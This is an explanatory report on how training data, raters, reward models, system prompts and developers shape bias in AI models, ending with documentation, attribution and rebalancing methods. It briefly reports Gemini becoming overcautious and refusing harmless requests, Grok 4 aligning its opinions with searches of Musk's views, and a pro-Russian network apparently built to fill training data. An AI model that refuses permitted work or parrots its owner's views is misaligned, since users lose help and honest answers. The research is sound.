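### When published text differs from what people think

State media make societal bias and data bias harder to tell apart. Suppose 1,000 people in a country each write one post about their government, and 600 of the posts are favourable. Censors delete 360 of the 400 critical posts, and the government's press office places 400 favourable articles on various websites. The web now has 1,040 texts about the government, of which 1,000 (96%) are favourable.

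A crawler that copies every page will produce a dataset that is 96% favourable. The dataset has no data bias as a record of what is online, and the problem is societal because the state decides what people can publish. If the dataset is used as a record of what people think, it has a data bias of 36 percentage points, since only 60% of people wrote something favourable. Arrest records present the same problem.

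Whether the bias is societal or in the data depends on what the developer wants the data to represent. If a user asks a chatbot whether people in a country with state-controlled media like their government, a good answer requires an estimate of public opinion, and the text published there is a poor guide to it. Whether the last election was fair depends on how officials ran it, so even a perfect record of public opinion would not be enough to answer that question.

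More pages from the same web would be just as skewed. A developer could look for writing by exiles or foreign reporters, but they may not be typical of the population either. Surveys might be a better check, although people who fear punishment for criticising the government may also hide their views from an interviewer.

Provenance can reveal part of the distortion. A record that names each text's author, and not just the website, would show that the press office wrote 400 of the 1,040 texts. Removing those 400 would lower the favourable share from 96% to 94% (600 of 640). Nearly all the remaining distortion comes from the 360 posts that the censors deleted, which a record of the dataset's contents would not list.

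## How annotators, reward models and developers shape outputs

ChatGPT's more favourable answers about China in Chinese could have come from the people who trained it rather than from state media. Trainer bias is a skew that comes from the judgements of those who rate, instruct or configure a model. It can enter through the ratings, the reward model built from them, or direct instructions such as a system prompt. A developer who wants to remove a skew needs to know which of these produced it, because hiring different raters won't remove a skew caused by the system prompt.

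### How much raters differ

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites two earlier findings. Sap and colleagues showed that people's beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic, and Santy and colleagues showed that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how ratings of chatbot answers differ between groups of people. Each of the 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, rated five answers to prompts about gender. A model without safety training wrote the answers, so that participants would see some offensive ones. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27%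 more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The percentages come from a type of regression that normally reports changes in odds, which makes them sound larger than they are. If half of the women call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of the men do. Politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had none on helpfulness ratings. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement about toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

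Other recent studies disagree about how much raters' backgrounds matter. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that judgements of harm in generated pictures varied between demographic groups. But in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better action in various scenarios, and their choices were consistent across demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant link between raters' backgrounds and their ratings. The subject being rated may explain part of the disagreement. All of Ali and colleagues' prompts concerned gender, and men and women probably differ more about that than about, say, a quarrel between neighbours.

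The same person can also judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that changes in a rater's state during the work are a separate source of skew, which a list of raters' ages and genders would not show.

### Whether different raters produce a different model

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. A language model scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each case, the group that rated a quality more strictly produced the models that did better on it.

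The choice of raters changed the model, but the way the researchers combined the ratings changed it more. The table shows how much different ways of handling disagreement reduced toxicity, compared with no training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
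| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity left little training data, which may account for much of the weak result in the last row. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked nearly as well as keeping them all. If two raters see nothing wrong with an answer and a third finds it very toxic, an average keeps some of the objection that a majority vote would discard.

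Recruiting more people from a group may not bring a model closer to that group. In the content moderation data that *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) examined, models' judgements diverged from those of the largest group of raters. Models from different organisations showed nearly the same pattern, which the paper suggests comes from pretraining. This explanation is reasonable but unconfirmed, since similar post-training data could also explain the similarity.

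Raters are also limited to the answers they see. Ali and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of people in five countries. If both answers about a government are cautious, a rater who wants a blunt one has no way to ask for it.

### Example answers and preference pairs

Raters' preferences may not be the part of post-training that most affects a model's political opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models during post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

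Training on example answers had a fast and strong effect. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. When it was trained on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written examples, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points. These shifts match the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The makers of both collections mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so this may well be unintended trainer bias.

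Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two popular collections of preference pairs, in which one answer is marked as better. They report that this changed the models' opinions very little. That holds for most of their results, but one training method raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points. They explain that the effect was generally small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style, such as length or tone, so the pairs contained little information about which opinion to hold.

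To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. The effect depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised the probability of a supportive answer about immigration by 53 percentage points when the pairs favoured support. Training with a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model changed it by at most two points, although a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. In theory, such training can greatly magnify a mild preference, but its effect here was much smaller.

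Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, compared training on examples with training on preferences as ways to reduce occupational stereotypes. Models tend to describe nurses with "communal" words such as "caring" and engineers with "agentic" words such as "ambitious". Mahesh tried to teach a Llama model to use at least one word of each kind for every occupation. Mahesh trained one version on 750 example sentences that did this, and another with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 750 pairs of sentences in which only the preferred sentence did. The first version used both kinds of word in 99.87% of its sentences, and the second in about 4.5%.

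The comparison favoured the examples, so the result is less decisive than it looks. The examples came from 18 templates that nearly spelled out the required sentence, and training on them used four times the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The test also counts words instead of stereotypes, so "The nurse was caring and helpful but never assertive with the doctors" would pass. Two thirds of the sentences from the preference-trained version contained neither kind of word, so they failed without necessarily stereotyping anyone. Mahesh concludes that preference learning cannot teach a model to combine two qualities. The safer conclusion is that a developer who knows what a good answer looks like should write some, because a few hundred preference pairs may not convey it.

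### Whose opinions reward models favour

Where developers do use a reward model, its scores replace the raters' judgments during most of the training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions seven open reward models scored highly. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

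How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, but the groups matched better were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising if one expects models to resemble college graduates. This may be partly due to the method, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will produce nearly even percentages and so look most like whichever group is most divided.

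Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee from the scene of an explosion, and the model has to score answers about who planted the bomb. Unless the question adds information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Some reward models scored stereotyped answers higher, though the stereotypes varied by model. Instructing the models to take a particular group's viewpoint did not overcome their biases.

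### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs from raters, so it starts with whatever that model learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this remains after the further training.

The study examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model was given a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This avoids a common problem with testing chatbots, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. There were 54 such prompts, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. The study then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified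 as agency words, such as "success" and "skills", or communion words, such as "love" and "friends".

When asked about good things, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for bad things. The effect sizes were medium, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

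The same difference appeared in the language models underneath, both before and after their own post-training. To compare two language models, Christian and colleagues calculated a score for each token from the probabilities *p* and *q* that the models gave it:

score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*)

The second factor is, up to a constant, the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Without the first factor, tokens that neither model would ever produce could dominate the results. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

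The ten reward models may have differed only because their developers used different ratings. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. In another series, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs.

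Identical ratings therefore produced reward models with different values, because preference pairs correct a model only on the matters they cover. Suppose a pretrained model answers "love" three times as often as "freedom", and raters never compare the two words. A reward model built on the same pretrained model might still score "love" 0.1 higher. If the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, training to the mathematical optimum multiplies the odds by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so the finished model answers "love" about eight times as often as "freedom". The pretrained leaning has counted twice, once through the main model and once through the reward model, and the result looks like a human preference.

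The experiment probably gives an upper estimate of how persistent such leanings are. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so training the whole model might erase more. One-word answers also differ greatly from ordinary chatbot use, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. The ratings did narrow the gap, so the results don't show that raters are unimportant.

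### Google's correction to Gemini

Developers can also set a target for outputs directly. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range and that, separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

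In his post, Raghavan located the problem in the Gemini app, whose image generation feature Google had built on its Imagen 2 model. He didn't specify whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both. Either way, the tuning produced a varied mix of people even for requests about a particular time and place, adding errors that no change to the training data would have removed.

### Changes to Grok's political answers

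xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has repeatedly changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to answer questions about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. Nolan (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval. In May, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok publicly repeated the idea until xAI disabled it.

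The changes that summer followed Musk's complaints. NPR Illinois (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the answer changed to low fertility rates. In July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, according to Fortune (2025).

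The *New York Times* tested how system prompts affected Grok by giving it 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC, under the prompts xAI had used on different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, it named the left. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, as FlowingData (2025) noted. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion, so its effect there may be hard to predict.

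The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. If the underlying model was the same, this is close to a controlled experiment, and it shows that a few sentences of instructions can change the political slant of a chatbot's answers within days.

A developer's views can shape a model's answers even when no one instructs the model to adopt them. In July 2025, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation and the instruction xAI added to the system prompt for Grok to rely on independent analysis. The skew came through retrieval, so it could have occurred even if Musk's opinion on the question appeared in neither the training text nor the raters' judgments.

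### Whether models share their makers' ideology

Few developers intervene so openly. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for subtler differences by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without requesting an opinion. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure.

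American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive values, while an early version of Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Baidu's model, aimed at the Chinese market, supported Chinese positions more than Alibaba's did.

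The evidence does not fully support the title. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to identify causes. Models from different countries still differed after averaging over languages, which suggests that developers' choices matter, but those choices include which texts to train on. The results for American companies also fit the title poorly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, but few people would say that the two companies' leaders resemble xAI's more than Google's. Another weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions and may not have detected its own slant.

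### Testing for neutrality

Developers have started to measure political slant themselves. According to Attack of the Fanboy, OpenAI says it tests ChatGPT for political bias in ways that resemble real use and publishes the results. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, ranked Grok a close second to Gemini for low political bias in early 2025, before that summer's changes. A change to a system prompt can make any such ranking outdated.

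The format of a test can also produce a slant. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) points out that many studies make models agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. A model that leans left when forced to choose may give both sides when it can write freely. That weakens the evidence for a general left-wing bias, though a user who wants a one-word answer will still get a slanted one. A company that tests its own product also has to decide whether "neutral" means declining to answer, presenting both sides at equal length or matching public opinion.

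### Imposing a view or correcting a skew

All this could mean that trainers impose their views on models. Grok's prompts are the clearest case. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also summarises earlier studies in which models leaned further left after training to follow instructions than before it. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one in the post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined.

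Alternatively, trainers may be correcting a skew that was already there. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on 84 unfinished sentences. The pretrained model often wrote as a partisan. It continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster, and it described the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice. The post-trained model gave balanced descriptions. Inside the model, the range of scores on a scale separating Republican from Democratic text shrank from 1.75 to 0.40. Tam adds that post-training suppressed the partisan patterns without removing them, so a prompt that invokes the user's own politics could bring them back.

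*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction training had a small or moderate effect on bias for most of the political questions it tested, but reversed the direction of the bias on some, such as one about stay-at-home parenting.

A single change can also both correct a model's error and move its output towards a target that someone chose. Suppose women make up 30% of engineers, a pretrained image generator shows women as 12% of engineers, and the developer's tuning raises this to 50%. The first 18 percentage points bring the pictures closer to the actual workforce, and the next 20 move them past it to the chosen target. Whether that second step corrects an injustice or imposes an opinion depends on the target, and measuring the model can't settle it.

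Researchers can determine where a skew came from by testing copies of the model saved after pretraining, after training on example answers and after preference training. They would test each copy with and without the system prompt, against a standard fixed in advance. If the skew is already present in the pretrained model and shrinks at each later stage, the trainers reduced it. If it first appears after training on the example answers, those answers introduced it. Researchers would then confirm the cause by changing one component at a time, as Ali and colleagues did with raters and Christian and colleagues did with pretrained models. For political questions, the hardest part is setting the standard, because people disagree about what a balanced answer would be.

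### Records of ratings and instructions

A provenance record that stops at the pretraining data would miss most of the causes in these cases. The record should also name the people or the model that wrote the example answers, since models trained on WildChat seem to have picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to stay neutral. For a reward model, it should name the language model the developer started from as well as the source of the ratings.

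A record of the ratings should include the instructions given to raters, which matter as much as who the raters were. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were asked to follow their own opinions rather than a set of rules. If a company gives raters detailed rules instead, their choices will partly reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the rules, which a table of the raters' nationalities would not show. The record should also include the individual ratings, because a majority vote hides how many people objected. Privacy limits how much the record can include about each rater, and the 2025 dataset was meant to prevent anyone from tracing the data to an individual.

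System prompts are the easiest part to record, since each is a short text with a date. The *New York Times* could recreate Grok's earlier behaviour because it had the old prompts. Google's post about Gemini describes the purpose of the tuning but doesn't give the tuning itself, so outsiders can't recreate the behaviour that produced the pictures from February 2024 in the same way.

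## Whether provenance records and data audits reduce bias

A developer could keep perfect records of a model's training data, raters and instructions and still release a biased model. A record reduces bias only if people act on it, which takes six steps:

1. Someone makes the record.
2. The record is accurate.
3. Someone who can change the model reads it.
4. That person notices a skew.
5. They change the data.
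6. The model's output becomes less skewed.

If any step fails, the output does not change. If each of the six steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8 to the power of 6). A data audit needs no written record, because the auditor examines the data directly, but someone still has to act on the findings.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes a standard document to accompany every dataset and lists reducing unwanted bias among the possible benefits. Hohensinner and colleagues likewise suggest that developers could mark the biased parts of a dataset and improve later training runs. Both works describe hoped-for benefits rather than measured ones, and most of the evidence covers only one or two of the steps between documenting or auditing data and reducing bias.

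OpenAI's correction of its safety filter for DALL·E 2 comes closest to a complete example of a data audit used to reduce bias. The company found that the filter had skewed the training data, reweighted the remaining pictures and checked the new output. But OpenAI was examining its own data, and outsiders had no record that would have let them do the same.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses each year what AI companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

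Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before.

Twenty of the indicators concern data. They cover the five largest sources of each kind of data (such as public datasets, licensed material and machine-written text), the instructions a company gives to people who write new data, how it processes what it collects, and the data's languages and subject areas. A researcher looking for the origin of a skew would find all of this useful.

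However, none of the 20 indicators covers who appears in the pictures or who wrote the text. A company could satisfy every indicator that requires a description without publishing the share of women among its pictures of engineers. The most useful indicator for bias may be whether a third party has direct access to the data, since an auditor with access could measure that share.

A company that releases a model's parameters may still disclose little else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release parameters, averaged 81 on the whole index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

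### What disclosure laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and, for text from the web, the domains that supplied the most content. For these models, the Act mentions methods of detecting bias only as part of the technical documentation that companies keep for the authorities, which the public doesn't see.

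California's AB 2013 gave developers of generative AI until January 2026 to post a similar summary. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. Neither law requires the public summary to state which groups or opinions the data overrepresent.

A list of domains can also miss the text that causes a skew. It would miss the Chinese state media wording in CulturaX, for example, because most of that wording came from sites not known to belong to the government or a news outlet.

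There is some early evidence on whether European rules make companies more open about data. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, such as usage policies, and little came from information about training data. The EU had published the code only a few months earlier, so companies had little time to change.

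### Whether the records are accurate

Existing records are often incomplete or wrong. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative examined more than 1,800 text datasets and reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them and frequently misclassified the licences they did give. A misclassified licence affects bias indirectly, because a developer who uses only openly licensed text will keep or drop the wrong sources.

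Licences are easier to check than a page's country or author, because someone can look up the original document. Even the most confident country labels that Al Ghussin and colleagues produced for FineWeb usually did not match the country declared on the page. A developer who used such labels to add more text from Jamaica could easily add text from somewhere else.

Errors also pass from one dataset to the next. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from the Latvian company Tilde and documents its data in unusual detail. Tilde combined existing collections, including CulturaX and FineWeb-2, instead of crawling the web itself, so it had to rely on the makers of those collections to have respected websites' refusals to be crawled. Because many developers build on the same collections, one mistake can end up in many provenance records.

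### Whether a datasheet helps engineers notice bias

A record also has to reach someone who understands why it matters. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each had about 25 minutes to plan a project for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to find faces in its security footage and later recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior".

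All the participants received the same 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately overrepresented men and light-skinned people, so about 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that described the source of the photographs as heavily male and white. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and Boyd noted when they first mentioned an ethical problem. They then answered increasingly direct questions in an interview.

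| | With datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an ethical issue while working | 7 | 4 |
| Raised one only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |
| Raised biased training data while working | 5 | 4 |

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it, and four mentioned their first ethical issue while reading it. One participant read all of it and jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant, but then said "I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had studied how the data's use might affect the people in the photographs.

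The results are encouraging but weak. If datasheets made no difference, randomly dividing the same 23 people would still produce a gap of at least seven to four in the datasheets' favour about 15% of the time. The gap for biased training data was only one person. Some of the other issues concerned the privacy of the people in the photographs.

The setting may also have made bias unusually easy to notice. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and bias in facial recognition was already well known. Even so, one participant without a datasheet, who had brought up a well-known project on bias in facial recognition, looked at the photographs and called them "almost uniformly distributed". A table of percentages might have corrected that impression.

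In the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue by the time Boyd had asked about them directly, so a manager might achieve much of a datasheet's effect just by asking. An engineer would still need facts about the data to answer, however, and four of the people with a datasheet considered looking for a different dataset. Nobody in the experiment changed any data or trained a model, so the effect on the software is unknown.

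### Tracing an output back to its training data

Engineers often work backward from a biased answer to find its origin. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples influenced a given output. One common method uses gradients. The gradient for a piece of text lists how quickly the model's penalty on that text would rise if each parameter increased. A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

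Let *g* be the gradient for a training example, *h* the gradient for the biased answer and *η* the learning rate. A single training step on the example changes the penalty on the answer by about

−*η* (*g* · *h*)

where *g* · *h* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with *g* = (2, 1), *h* = (1, 3) and *η* = 0.01. Then *g* · *h* is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and the step lowers the penalty by about 0.05. A lower penalty means a more probable answer, so this example made the model a little more likely to give it. Adding up the changes from every step that used the example gives an estimate of its total influence.

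A real model has billions of parameters, so each gradient contains billions of numbers, and the training data can contain billions of documents. Researchers have found shortcuts, but *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods as still computationally burdensome. It also reports that the estimates become unstable when a model is trained in several stages with different data and goals, as most commercial models are.

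Stereotypes are particularly hard to remove by tracing them to their sources. A model may have learned a birthday from one web page, but it learned to follow "engineer" with "he" from a huge number of pages, each contributing very little. A ranking of the ten most influential pages would give the developer ten examples of the pattern, but deleting them would change almost nothing.

Text matching takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the Olmo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. This works well for a copied slogan. But if a model writes "The engineer checked his drawings", a match shows that someone had written those words before and doesn't explain why the model produced "his". The search may also find no match even when the stereotype came from the data.

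### Training a model to name its sources

Mo and colleagues tried to avoid searching for the source of an answer by training the model to output it. Their method, DebugLM, gives each dataset its own tag. Post-training uses two versions of each example. One is the ordinary question and answer, and the other adds a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the two versions. A developer can then add the marker to a question to get a tag with the answer, while ordinary users see no tag.

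They tested the method on eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, using five datasets that covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. The table shows how often each method identified the right dataset for new questions.

| Method | Llama 3, % | Qwen 3, % |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shared keywords | 58.0 | 57.2 |
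| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Separate small classifier | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| DebugLM | 95.9 | 95.7 |

The separate classifier, a one-billion-parameter model, was slightly more accurate than DebugLM. DebugLM did better on questions that required facts from two sources. It named both sources at least once in ten attempts in more than 99% of cases, compared with about 95% for the classifier. DebugLM also remained accurate when the model could answer only with a single letter, which left the text-matching methods with almost nothing to match.

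The main drawback is the extra training. Using two versions of each example roughly doubles the amount of post-training text to process, and a developer can't add the tags to a finished model without training it further. Mo and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work with the millions of overlapping sources in a web crawl.

A correct tag doesn't necessarily name the dataset that taught the model its answer. Qwen 3 correctly answered 77.1% of the questions on hazardous knowledge before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, so it had learned most of the answers elsewhere, yet it attributed all of them to the dataset on hazardous knowledge. The model seems to have learned to recognise which dataset a question resembles rather than where its own behaviour came from.

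This distinction matters for social bias. Suppose that medical and legal datasets both describe doctors as men, but the model learned the stereotype mainly in pretraining. If a user asked for a story about a doctor, the model would probably name the medical dataset as the source. A developer who then removed that dataset would lose useful medical examples without removing the stereotype. Mo and colleagues mention detecting bias as a possible use of DebugLM, but they did not test it on social bias.

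DebugLM can also make a model refuse questions related to a chosen dataset. The models refused nearly all of those questions and almost none of the others. Refusal could be useful for questions about dangerous chemistry, but it is a poor fix for a stereotype about engineers, because developers still want the model to discuss engineers.

### How far reweighting can go

Once a developer has found a skew, the simplest correction is to use some of the existing examples more often. If women appear in a share *s* of the pictures of engineers, and the developer counts each of those pictures *w* times, the new share is

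*t* = *ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*)

Solving for *w* gives the weight needed to reach a target share *t*:

*w* = *t*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *t*))

Raising the share from 20% to 30% takes a weight of about 1.7, and reaching 50% takes a weight of 4. But a model may start to memorise examples that are repeated too often, and the extra copies use computing time without adding much information. Bergmanis and colleagues planned to train on no document more than 2.5 times, because they expected the risk of memorisation to rise at three or four repetitions.

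With the same limit, a picture dataset with 20% women could reach only about 38%. To get to 50%, the developer would also have to remove 30 of every 80 pictures of men, or find new pictures of women engineers. New pictures are the best option where they exist, because they add more people instead of repeating the same few.

These calculations describe the training data, not the model's output. Swapping pronouns in Olmo 2's training text reduced the model's gender bias, so correcting data can work, but the developer still has to test the new model.

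### Giving smaller languages more weight

TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that supports 34 European languages, is a practical example of large-scale rebalancing. Bergmanis and colleagues wanted it to work about equally well in 17 of those languages, mostly from central and eastern Europe. Bias here means unequal treatment of languages, such as most models writing much better English than Latvian.

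In an inventory of the data, English had 397.4 billion tokens and Latvian had 9.8 billion, a ratio of about 41 to 1. Repeating the Latvian text 2.35 times reduced the ratio to about 17 to 1. The developers then varied the mix during training, using roughly equal amounts of each language in the first 7.5% and the last 25% of the training text and following the natural proportions more closely in the middle. They also redesigned the tokens so that the same sentence would need a similar number in each of the 17 languages.

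Professional editors then marked the errors in texts by TildeOpen and two other open models of similar size. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. In Estonian, it made about half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. Only two editors worked on each language, but the differences are large.

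On school exam questions in their original languages, however, TildeOpen scored 66.6%, ahead of EuroLLM at 62.5% but behind Gemma 2 at 71.2%. Repeating a language's text during training seems to have taught the model to write that language well, but its general knowledge seems to have depended more on other factors.

It isn't certain how much of the improvement came from rebalancing, because the models the editors compared also differed in their tokens, source texts and number of parameters. To isolate the effect, the developers would have had to train a second TildeOpen on the unbalanced data, which they say they couldn't afford. Still, this case covers most of the six steps, since the developers counted the text in each language, changed the mix and found fewer errors in two of the languages they wanted to help.

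### Filtering Russian state propaganda

The same developers also tried to correct a political skew. They were concerned about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Bergmanis and colleagues cite an investigation which concluded that the network apparently aimed mainly to fill AI training data rather than reach human readers. They also cite an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some of those chatbots may have found the claims through a web search, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of training data alone.

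The developers first filtered the data by provenance, blocking domains on several lists, including domains that the EU had sanctioned and domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. When they examined the remaining Russian text, they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

The developers then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups according to the words they contained, and removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They argued that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine and many positive statements about LGBT people, so Russian text on these subjects mostly reflects one permitted view. They did not filter any other language by subject.

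A filter of this kind reduces the amount of text on a subject without changing the balance of opinion within it. For example, if 900 of 1,000 Russian-language documents about the war support the Russian government, and the filter removes 90% of the documents regardless of their opinion, 90 of the remaining 100 still support it. The overall balance changes only because documents in other languages now make up a larger share of the total. If there are 500 of those and 100 support the government, the share of all documents that supports it falls from 67% to 32%.

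When asked about the war, the model might therefore give a different answer in Latvian but still give the official one in Russian. It might also have less information about Russian history, or about Russians who oppose the war, because the filter removed their writing too. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

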